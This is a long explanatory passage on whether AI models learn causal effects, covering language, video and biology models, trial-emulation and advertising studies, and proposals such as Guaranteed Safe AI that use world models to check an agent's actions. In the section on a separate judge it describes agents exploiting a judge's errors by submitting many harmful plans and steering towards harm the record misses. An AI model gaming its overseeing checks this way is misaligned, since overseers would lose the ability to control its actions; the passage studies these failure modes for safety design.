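More passive data can't remove a hidden confounder, but it might teach a model how to run experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate an expert that intervened on the variables in a small causal system to find out which affected which, then used the findings to reach a goal. In new systems, the agents experimented in the same way and used causal links that never appeared in their training data.

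This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the agents learned only a procedure from the recordings and found the effects by experiment. As Lange and Kording point out, an agent that can act often doesn't need to solve the much harder problem of learning causes by watching.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict text could learn such a strategy from a few examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations. Language models are trained on many accounts of experiments, so they may have learned a lot about how to discover causes. This helps only when a model can try things safely, so it can't help a company that needs to know the effect of an action before anyone takes it.

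### Causal facts and causal arithmetic

Text also contains many statements about what causes what. *Causal Parrots*, a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues, argues that language models can talk about causes because they repeat such statements, and that they don't have causal models of the things they describe. High scores on everyday causal questions can't refute this, because the answers could have been in the training data.

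Two benchmarks from the same year were designed to make recall less useful. *CLadder* presents a short story that specifies a causal graph and some probabilities, then asks a yes-or-no question about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. Some of the stories use invented words or contradict common sense. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, answered about 62% of the questions correctly, and about 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps.

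*Corr2Cause* tests whether language models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated or independent, an inference similar to the PC algorithm's. The 17 models tested scored close to chance. Further training improved the scores, but the improvement largely disappeared when the variables were renamed or the questions rephrased.

These results come from models that are now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can reason from information in the question, which in both benchmarks includes the variables and either the graph or the independences. A company with an incomplete log would first have to find that information.

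### Solving puzzles, mispredicting moves

Newer tests ask models to predict the consequences of physical actions. In *Acting Without Knowing*, Allen (2026) tested multimodal models, which take in both images and text, on virtual physics puzzles. In each puzzle, a model places a tool in the scene so that the resulting motion achieves a goal. The model is shown what happened and can then try a different placement. Allen also asked the models to predict the results of their own moves and of new ones on the same puzzles.

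The models sometimes solved the puzzles, but they often wrongly predicted what their successful moves would do. Their predictions for new actions were also less consistent than people's. The relationship between solving puzzles and predicting well varied from model to model, so a high puzzle score did not guarantee good predictions.

A model that gets feedback after each attempt can improve its placement by trial and error without ever forecasting the result. Similarly, the theorem about agents that pursue only immediate results shows that even perfect success on one-step goals needn't require knowledge of the transition probabilities. An evaluation of causal knowledge therefore has to collect the model's prediction before the action takes place.

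*ENACT* (2026) tests models with 8,972 questions about household activities in a simulator. In the forward task, a model gets a first image and a list of actions and must put the later images in order. In the inverse task, it gets the images in order and must put the actions in order. Models consistently did better at the inverse task, which means they were better at explaining a change they had seen than at predicting one. They did worse than humans, and the gap grew much wider as the sequences got longer.

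A model can also choose the right type of action but misjudge its details, an error that a multiple-choice test would miss. In *ReactHuman* (2026), models decide how a simulated person should react to moving objects, for example by catching or dodging them. Even when they chose correctly, the hands ended up a median of 0.48 metres from where the object arrived, and 89% of the misses fell short. The models reached with the arms but didn't step forward.

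The same models seemed to infer the physics from the type of object. They dodged foam ceiling panels in 49 of 56 decisions, just as they would have dodged heavy slabs. An object's speed had almost no effect on which action they chose. These models may be able to state that foam is light and that fast objects arrive sooner, but the benchmark results suggest they don't reliably apply these facts to a scene.

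*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared what five recent Claude models say with what they do. Each model faced six everyday scenarios, first in text and then while controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

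The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures don't estimate how often failures would happen in ordinary use. The failures may also come more from faulty perception than from missing causal knowledge, though either is equally bad for someone relying on the model's predictions. A model that represents knives as dangerous to toddlers can still do harm if it doesn't recognise what the robot is holding.

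Pretrained models can predict at least some physical effects. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention that Claude has planned a rover's route on Mars and that Astra, another general-purpose model, has beaten specialised robot models at handling objects. But the ability to predict effects is uneven, and how well a model acts or talks is an unreliable guide to it.

### Missed grasps that succeed on video

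Video world models have a similar weakness. The earlier discussion of CausalWM suggested testing whether a bottle stays put when the gripper misses it, and the WorldOracle benchmark includes this kind of case. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the benchmark's developers gave seven leading models the starting state and actions from real robot recordings. In one recording, the arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting the fruit.

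The models follow the arm much better than the object it is supposed to move. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. Errors also accumulate, because each contact between robot and object sets the starting point for the next. These are the scores for how closely the generated video matched the recording from a single camera:

| Model | First 30 seconds | Complete sequence |
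|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 |

O'Shei attributes the false successes to training on demonstrations, in which an object nearly always moves with the gripper that closes near it. Recordings with few missed grasps contain little information about what happens after one, which is another form of the positivity problem. If this explanation is right, recordings of failed attempts should help more than more recordings of successes. GE-Sim 2.0's much smaller decline suggests that the problem isn't inherent in video models.

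Another difficulty, besides rare failures, is that some causes are barely visible. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes tests in which the scene or the action stays almost the same while a hidden physical property changes. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along the same path each time, but the height of contact or the friction of the floor varies. The wall tends to tip over when pushed high and slide when pushed low. Models often produced plausible videos or explanations that didn't depend correctly on the property that decided the outcome.

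A system that explains an event correctly in words may still generate an incorrect video of it. *One Model, Two Physical Stories* (2026) reports that the text and video modes of Cosmos3-Super run largely on separate parameters. The system could therefore describe a ball's bounce correctly but generate a video in which the ball bounces to the wrong height.

However, a pretrained model doesn't have to hold all the physics in its own parameters. *The Flip Test* (2026), which concludes that video world models fail to learn the state of the world, includes a task where a box sits at the edge of a table and either stays or falls, depending on how far it overhangs. One of the agents measures the scene, rebuilds it in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and runs the simulation to get its answer. The simulator is an explicit causal model, so anyone can move the box two centimetres and run it again. The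 agent spends 57% of its time on measurement and 9% on running the simulation, and its answer can't be better than those measurements.

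## How closely do effects learned from observation match experiments?

The most direct way to check an effect estimated from observational data is to run an experiment on the same action and compare the results. Researchers have done this many times for drugs and advertisements. In biology, they have tested the harder task of predicting the results of experiments on genes or cells that were never altered in the model's training data.

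### Drug trials and insurance claims

The best-known comparison in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the project's attempt to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims, which record diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. For each trial, the team searched three databases for patients who met the entry criteria and had just started one of the treatments. They matched patients on propensity scores to balance more than 100 recorded characteristics, and registered each plan before looking at the outcomes.

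Most of the results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that patients on the drug had the bad outcome at 80% of the comparison group's rate. Four of the pairs show how much the results varied:

| Trial | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
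| IMPACT (lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

In LEADER, matching removed most of the bias. In HORIZON-PFT, the raw comparison got the direction of the effect wrong, as it did for the server restarts, and matching corrected it.

The SAVOR-TIMI trial found no effect, but an analysis of insurance claims suggested a 19% reduction in risk. The trial compared the drug with a placebo, which nobody takes in ordinary care, so the claims analysis compared it with an older and much cheaper class of medicine. The researchers expected some confounding to remain, because patients on the two kinds of drug probably differ in wealth, and claims contain little information about wealth.

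The IMPACT result likely has a different cause. Participants had to stop their usual medication when the trial began, which can temporarily increase flare-ups, so the trial partly measured the effect of stopping a drug. The patients in the claims data had not been told to stop.

Over all the pairs, the correlation between the trial and claims results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In the 16 pairs where the claims study copied the trial's design closely, it was 0.93, compared with 0.53 in the other 16. Four design problems put a pair in the second group:

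- Patients started the drug in hospital. Claims don't record hospital medication, so the claims study began at the first prescription after discharge and missed the drug's early effect.
- The trial made patients stop an existing medication, as in IMPACT.
- The trial first gave everybody one of the treatments and kept those who responded well. Claims don't show who responded.
- The drug took a long time to work. Patients in ordinary care stayed on it for 4 to 18 months, compared with 24 to 36 months in the trials.

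In each case, the two studies differed in what patients received, when the studies began or which patients they included. Much of the gap between 0.93 and 0.53 may therefore come from comparing answers to different questions. Hidden confounding probably also contributed, since the second group includes SAVOR-TIMI and two other trials with similarly poor substitutes for a placebo. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, a follow-up analysis of 29 of the pairs, found that much of the disagreement was due to delayed effects and the first three problems on the list, excluding the selection of good responders.

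These figures are a best case, because the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders appear in claims data, and it divided the pairs into two groups only after the results were known. Dropping one or two unusual pairs moves the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86, depending on which are dropped.

The team also used control outcomes, for which it already knew the right answer, to check for hidden confounding. For example, the choice between two blood-clot drugs shouldn't affect admissions for pneumonia, but in one claims study, patients on the newer drug had 17% fewer, which suggests they were healthier to begin with. Of the 35 control outcomes, 83% came out as expected. A company could do the same with its restart log by checking whether restarts appear to affect something they can't, such as outages in the week before the restart.

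### A wider set of medical comparisons

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies, including the RCT-DUPLICATE ones. The table compares the two projects, and its last column gives the share of pairs whose results differed by no more than chance would usually explain.

| Pairs | Number | Correlation | Claims or other observational estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | Difference within the range of chance |
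|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close copies | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| 2026 review, close copies | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

If both methods measured the same effect without bias, about 95% of pairs would pass the test in the last column. The close copies' pass rate is near that, but a pair can also pass because its estimates are imprecise. The observational estimates weren't consistently too high or too low, and 59% of them were within 20% of the trial's figure.

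The timing of an action also has to match the experiment's. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that copied the design of IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis, and got a matching result. Conventional analyses got the opposite answer because of survivor bias. Only patients who live long enough to start late are counted as late starters, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

Every study in the review came after the trial it copied, and only 35% had a public protocol, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods until their results matched the trial's. An earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues found that, across 16 comparisons, observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the effects of treatment on mortality. Most of those earlier studies weren't designed to copy a trial, so differences in design could also help explain why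 later studies have matched trials more closely.

RCT-DUPLICATE has predicted the results of two trials before they were reported, and both predictions passed all of the project's tests of agreement. For one trial, the hazard ratio was 0.91 in the insurance claims data and 0.98 in the trial. For the other, it was 1.35 in the claims data and 1.28 in the trial, but that trial was so imprecise that any estimate between 0.59 and 2.79 would have fallen inside its confidence interval.

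### Facebook's advertising experiments

Advertising offers a cleaner test of whether adjustment removes confounding, because the experiment and the observational estimate can cover the same advertisement, weeks and users. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 1,673 outcomes from 663 large experiments on Facebook.

In each experiment, Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the advertisement, or a control group, who couldn't. In the median experiment, only 77% of the test group saw it, so the experimental estimate uses the random assignment as an instrument, as with the randomly suggested restarts.

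For the observational estimates, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared test-group users who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond. They made one estimate by grouping users by propensity score and another with double machine learning, a doubly robust method. They trained about 10,000 neural networks for the analysis.

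The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an outcome among people who saw the advertisement, compared with what they would have done without it:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

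Adjustment brought both methods closer to the experiment than the raw comparison in about four-fifths of cases. Even so, double machine learning differed from the experiment by a statistically significant amount for 75% of the outcomes. An advertiser who needs a 10% rise in sales to break even could rely on the 24% estimate and keep paying for a campaign that loses money.

The 5,000 features weren't enough because they left out much of what decided who saw the advertisement. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space to fill. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and remaining budgets, the quality of the advertisements, and a constantly updated prediction of what the user will do. But most of the features came from the Sunday before the campaign, and the predictions came from the first auction in which Facebook considered the user.

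Suppose a user starts looking for a sofa in the second week of a campaign. The user is now more likely to buy a sofa even without seeing an advertisement, and an updated prediction makes a sofa advertisement more likely to win the auction. Data recorded before the campaign show neither change, so Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook could record the state of every auction, but it runs billions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

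They also mention a 2021 paper by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that did keep these records and accurately recovered the effect found by an experiment. That is only one comparison, but it supports their diagnosis. The diagnosis also matters for AI systems, because Facebook's log records decisions made by software. The information behind those decisions existed in digital form, but the company didn't keep it.

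### Learning from past experiments

Experiments can also help estimate the effects of campaigns that nobody tested. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) treats each of 2,226 Meta advertising experiments as one training example. A model learns to predict the measured effect from features of the campaign, such as how many buyers had recently clicked on the advertisement. Adjusting for those clicks would ordinarily bias an estimate because the advertisement causes them, but here they only need to predict the experimental result well.

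On campaigns left out of training, PIE's model explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar. The standard industry method, which credits sales to the last advertisement a person clicked in the previous week, explained 19%. The difference in decisions was smaller, because a badly wrong estimate can still be on the right side of the threshold for a decision. PIE led to a different choice from the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for the standard method.

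PIE avoids the problem of unrecorded reasons because it learns from randomised campaigns, but it assumes that a new campaign resembles them.

### Genes that nobody has altered before

Biologists have tested what happens as that resemblance weakens. Several teams have trained large networks on millions of undisturbed cells, then trained them further on experiments that change the activity of particular genes. The teams hope the networks will learn how genes affect one another and be able to predict the results of new experiments.

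Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with much simpler methods. In their first test, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple method added up the two separate effects:

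prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result with no change

All seven models had substantially larger errors than a prediction made by adding the two changes' separate effects. Adding them can't predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum. The models were supposed to find these interactions, but none found them better than a method that always predicted no change from the undisturbed cells.

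In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in the training data. None was consistently more accurate than a baseline that predicts the average of all the training experiments. Three of the models predicted nearly the same activity for most genes whichever gene was altered, much like a world model that ignores its action input.

The best method in this benchmark was a linear model trained on data from experiments on a different type of cell. Information from the huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly. The benchmark used four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

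### Results from 2026

Newer models do better on some measures. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* covers 13 methods and 25 datasets. PerturbNet was better than the other methods at identifying which genes respond to a new alteration or combination of alterations. But no method worked consistently on new cell types, and the large pretrained models underestimated the extra effect when two alterations reinforced each other.

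Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Many genes barely respond to a given experiment, so a model can predict a cell's overall state well by predicting that little will change. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models it tested could approximate the overall state, but their predictions of the change correlated only modestly with the real change, which is what matters for judging an action. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, mentions several benchmarks that use measures more favourable to the large models and concludes that "the jury is still out".

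Competition results are similar. More than 1,200 teams entered a 2025 contest to predict the effects of altering genes in human stem cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models didn't consistently beat simple baselines, and almost all had a higher average error per gene than the baseline. The winning team combined a neural network with basic statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in earlier experiments. Some high scores came from knowing the scoring rule, since exaggerating every predicted change raised one of the measures.

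Entrants in that contest could train on other experiments in the same cells. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) is harder because, for each of its six cell lines, entrants see only undisturbed cells and a list of genes whose activity will be reduced. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) calls a new cell type the hardest setting and notes that all six lines are far from any public data. *VCBench* (2026) shows that this distance matters, since models were worse at finding the affected genes when the benchmark used a measure of similarity to choose which cell types to hold back than when it chose them at random.

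### What separates the successes from the failures

Three conditions account for most of these results. Where experimenters randomised the past actions, nobody needs to know the reasons for them.

| Case | Were the reasons for acting on record? | Was it the same action in both? | Did the data include similar actions? | Agreement with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, close copies of trials | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Good |
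| Drugs, other trials | Partly | Often not | Yes | Weak |
| Facebook, adjustment | No | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Facebook, learning from experiments | Randomised | Yes | Yes | Good |
| New pairs of genes | Randomised | Yes | Each gene separately | Good for sums, poor for interactions |
| New types of cell | Randomised | Yes | In other cells only | Unreliable |

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. The Facebook estimates were wrong despite billions of examples of the action. The gene models had data from real experiments but failed when the new case was too different from those experiments.

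Many of an AI system's actions would be routine, and developers could meet all three conditions for these by logging the system's inputs or randomising some harmless choices. The conditions are harder to meet for an action without precedent. Suppose an AI agent that manages the company's servers proposes to restart two machines at once, each of which takes over when the other is down. The log contains hundreds of restarts of one machine or the other, none of which interrupted the service, but nobody has ever restarted both together.

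The agent's reasons for this proposal can be fully recorded, but that doesn't help, because there are no past outcomes to go with them. The nearest precedents are restarts by engineers, whose reasons are mostly not in the log. The action is well defined, since the agent's command specifies exactly which machines to restart and when, but it differs from the "restart" in the log, which always left another machine running.

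The third condition fails by definition. The best available substitute is to divide the action into familiar parts and add up their effects, an approach that was hard to outperform for pairs of genes. Only about 4% of the measured responses in that dataset were interactions, so a sum is usually a good guess. For the two servers, the sum predicts no interruption, but the service goes down. A model could predict this only if it represented how each machine takes over for the other. The company can get that information from the system's design or by restarting a spare pair of servers.

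## Why are causal world models proposed for judging the actions of AI systems?

Some researchers want a causal world model to check an AI agent's proposals, such as the double restart, before the agent carries them out. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A check should judge an action by what it would cause.
2. It therefore needs P(harm given do(action), context), the probability of harm if the agent takes this action in this situation.
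3. Nobody can try out disastrous actions to measure this probability, so the estimate has to come from existing data.
4. Mechanisms stay the same when the actor changes, so a model of them can cover actions that nobody has taken.
5. The judge should be separate from the agent that acts.

Guaranteed Safe AI and LawZero's Scientist AI are both based on versions of this argument. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate such probabilities without pursuing goals of its own.

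### Outputs and outcomes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that without a world model, one can only verify how an AI system's outputs relate to its inputs. But many safety requirements are about outcomes. For example, the text of the two restart commands does not show that they are dangerous together.

But many checks need only the output. If an agent's email contains a customer's password, a classifier can detect that without predicting what the recipient will do. Other requirements, such as a ban on opening accounts in people's names without their consent, aren't about consequences.

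A fixed rule against taking down both machines of a pair would also stop the double restart. Dalrymple and colleagues list other cases that need no complex world model, including DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and chips that only work in a permitted area. But somebody has to foresee each danger to write a rule against it. Rules also block harmless exceptions, such as restarting a pair that isn't in service.

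### Why the probability needs a do

A guardrail based on the raw frequencies in the log could repeat the manager's mistake by blocking restarts and letting the agent leave faulty servers alone.

Not every proposal writes the do explicitly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give this formula as one way to calculate the harm from taking action a in state s, where s′ is the next state:

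P(harm given s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ given s, a) × P(harm given s′)

They apply it to an agent that sees the whole state of its environment, where no hidden cause can influence both the action and the result. The same formula would give the misleading 34% for a restart if applied to the log without severity.

A plain classifier trained to predict harm does as well as a causal model for routine actions, if all the reasons those actions were taken in the past were recorded.

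The check may also need to compare an action's risk with the risk of the alternative. If a restart carries a 25% risk of an outage but not restarting carries a 40% risk, blocking the restart makes an outage more likely. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". This requires estimating two do-probabilities, one for the action and one for doing nothing. Someone also has to define what doing nothing means in each situation, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a database.

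### Disasters nobody can rehearse

Bengio and colleagues want safety guarantees that don't rely on potentially harmful exploration. But if people avoid an action because it might be harmful, there will be little data about it. They note that their theories give transition probabilities only for combinations of state and action that have a non-zero probability under the theory, which is the positivity condition again.

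More actions can be rehearsed than it may seem. The company can restart a spare pair of machines, and a software agent can practise on a copy of a database. But testing can't easily rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, which suggests that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This evidence is weak, because a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. It would take about three million miles without a failure to reach the usual 95% confidence.

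Even that figure holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to autonomous vehicles, the old test no longer applies.

### How far mechanisms carry over

Replacing the engineers with an AI agent changes when servers get restarted, but it may not change what a restart does. If it doesn't, a causal model stays valid when the actor changes, which is the best reason to prefer one.

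But an action's effects may also change when an AI agent takes it instead of a person. An agent can restart a thousand servers in a second, which has effects that restarting one server does not. People also react differently depending on who is acting, as drivers do around autonomous vehicles.

A mechanism can also stay the same without the model ever having learned it, as with the double restart.

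### A separate judge

If the agent assesses its own plans, a mistake that makes a plan look good may also make it look safe. If a separate system judges the plans, people don't need to understand how the agent works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues accept any method of training the agent, as long as the check covers what the agent does. They also suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than a skilled agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

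A judge and an agent can make the same errors even if they are separate models, because two models trained on the same logs can be biased by the same confounder. A capable agent may also exploit the judge's mistakes, as a game-playing controller did in 2018 with errors in its learned model of the game. If a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

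Bengio and colleagues also worry that if the system records harm through some part of the environment, an agent might steer towards unusual states in which harm occurs but does not appear in the record.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

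They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column shows the grades applied to the server example.

| Level | World model | For the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | An agent trained on the log |
| 1 | A black-box simulator learned from data | A network that predicts the next hour's readings |
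| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models made by people | A posterior over causal graphs that takes the engineers' own diagram seriously |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | A graph whose every arrow and probability the engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A proof that starts from the physics of the hardware |
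| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the agent's software can never send both restart commands |

Level 5 is in effect a fixed rule with a proof, so neither end of the scale uses a world model. Levels 2 and 3 use explicit causal models. One suggested route to Level 2 uses generative flow networks, the method DAG-GFlowNet uses to sample graphs. A single system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

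The verifier has its own scale, from 0 (no guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Dalrymple and colleagues want Level 8 or above, which ordinary testing and red-teaming do not reach. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Even "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

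Their eight examples of possible applications differ greatly in what the world model must contain. Translating a program from one language to another requires a model of only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, while stabilising the climate requires a model of how the whole climate system responds to interventions.

### A complete check of two restarts

Suppose the company's specification is that a maintenance plan must have at most a 5% chance of interrupting the service. In the world model, one machine can run the service alone, a restart takes a machine offline for a few minutes, and the other machine fails during that time with probability at most p.

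The log shows 300 restarts of one machine or the other, none of which interrupted the service. If p were above 1%, a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance, so the engineers set p at 1%. The verifier then evaluates two plans:

- Restart both machines at once: an interruption is certain, so the verifier rejects the plan.
- Restart one machine, wait until it is back, then restart the other: the probability of an interruption is at most 1% + 1% = 2%, so the verifier accepts the plan. Adding the two risks gives a valid upper limit even if the failures are related.

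The proof is correct, but its conclusion is only as accurate as p. If the engineers had restarted machines mainly at quiet times, the 1% would be a poor guide to a busy afternoon, when the remaining machine has to carry twice its normal load. If that machine failed 10% of the time under such a load, the plan could have a 20% chance of interrupting the service and still have a valid certificate. The model needs the failure rate under do(restart) at the time the agent has chosen.

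Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model in a simple way. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this lower bound is 98% for two steps, and the limit on the risk of the two restarts rises from 2% to about 4%. For 100 steps, the lower bound is only 37%. Long plans therefore need an extremely reliable model, and the verifier can't calculate ε from the model itself.

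### Can anyone model the open world?

Most criticism has focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very hard to get data on the starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares what one kind of proposal would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

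One reply to the critics is that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe, responding to Dickson, notes that the specification can allow some probability of harm. This reading of the proposal seems right, but it doesn't make the probability any easier to calculate.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. First, the model should represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantees are weaker when less is known. Second, any other safety strategy also relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model.

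The last answer is the most interesting, but on balance it is not enough. The theorems about capable agents do suggest that such a system would contain an accurate model of some kind, but they barely cover rare events, and disasters are rare events. The judge also has to be right about every plan it approves, because an attacker needs only one that works. Even if an accurate model exists, people may not be able to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

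One way to avoid modelling human psychology is for the world model to list what a person might do, without probabilities, and for the verifier to show that the plan is safe in every case. This works well for a pedestrian who might step into the road at any moment, because a car can slow down, but it works badly for an agent that sends messages. Almost any email could lead to harm if the recipient reacted in a certain way, so a verifier that considers every possible reaction will approve almost no emails. Deciding which reactions to leave out would still require a model of human psychology.

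A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) asks how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible behaviors that is sure to include whatever people actually do. The question matters because the post presents the approach as a response to AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology.

Even with a guarantee, it makes sense to monitor a system while it runs, because the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Another comment on the post argues that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for observations that contradict the model and then switching to a backup controller. This can prevent an accident when a self-driving car meets unfamiliar traffic, but it helps less with a single irreversible action, because the accident may be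 the first observation that contradicts the model.

### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

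In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that was to develop machine learning systems for this workflow. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the programme would have paid for now seemed likely to be developed anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

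It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the first-round projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and she makes cybersecurity the initial focus. ARIA's *Funded projects* page advertises rolling grants for that work, and some of the mathematical teams are still developing languages for world models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

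ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of world models, so the change isn't evidence that the original plan couldn't work. But the programme has moved towards the problems where a world model is easiest to write down. Verified software has a good record on such problems. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, Ammann suggests the goal may have to shift from proving correctness to checking consistency.

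### Previewing actions on the web

Meanwhile, developers have built much less formal simulators, which belong at Level 1. Web agents are a natural place to use them because placing an order or changing a privacy setting can be hard to undo. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, present WebDreamer, which previews each action in words:

1. A language model looks at the page, proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
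2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change.
3. Another call to a language model scores the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average and starts again from the new page.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks. The agents used 2024 models, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

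| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Preview by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Preview by Dreamer-7B, a small model trained for the job | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Preview by the same small model before that training | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Trying actions for real and backtracking | 26.2 | – | – |

The samples are small, and on Mind2Web-Live, GPT-4o's previews added five completed tasks out of 104. Across all three benchmarks, they raised the total from 88 to 118 out of 437, which is unlikely to be chance. The simulation itself seems to help, because scoring the proposed actions without predicting their results gave only a small gain on a set of shopping tasks.

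Looking two or three imagined steps ahead made things worse. The language model tended to propose actions that weren't available on the predicted page, and all the options began to look about equally promising.

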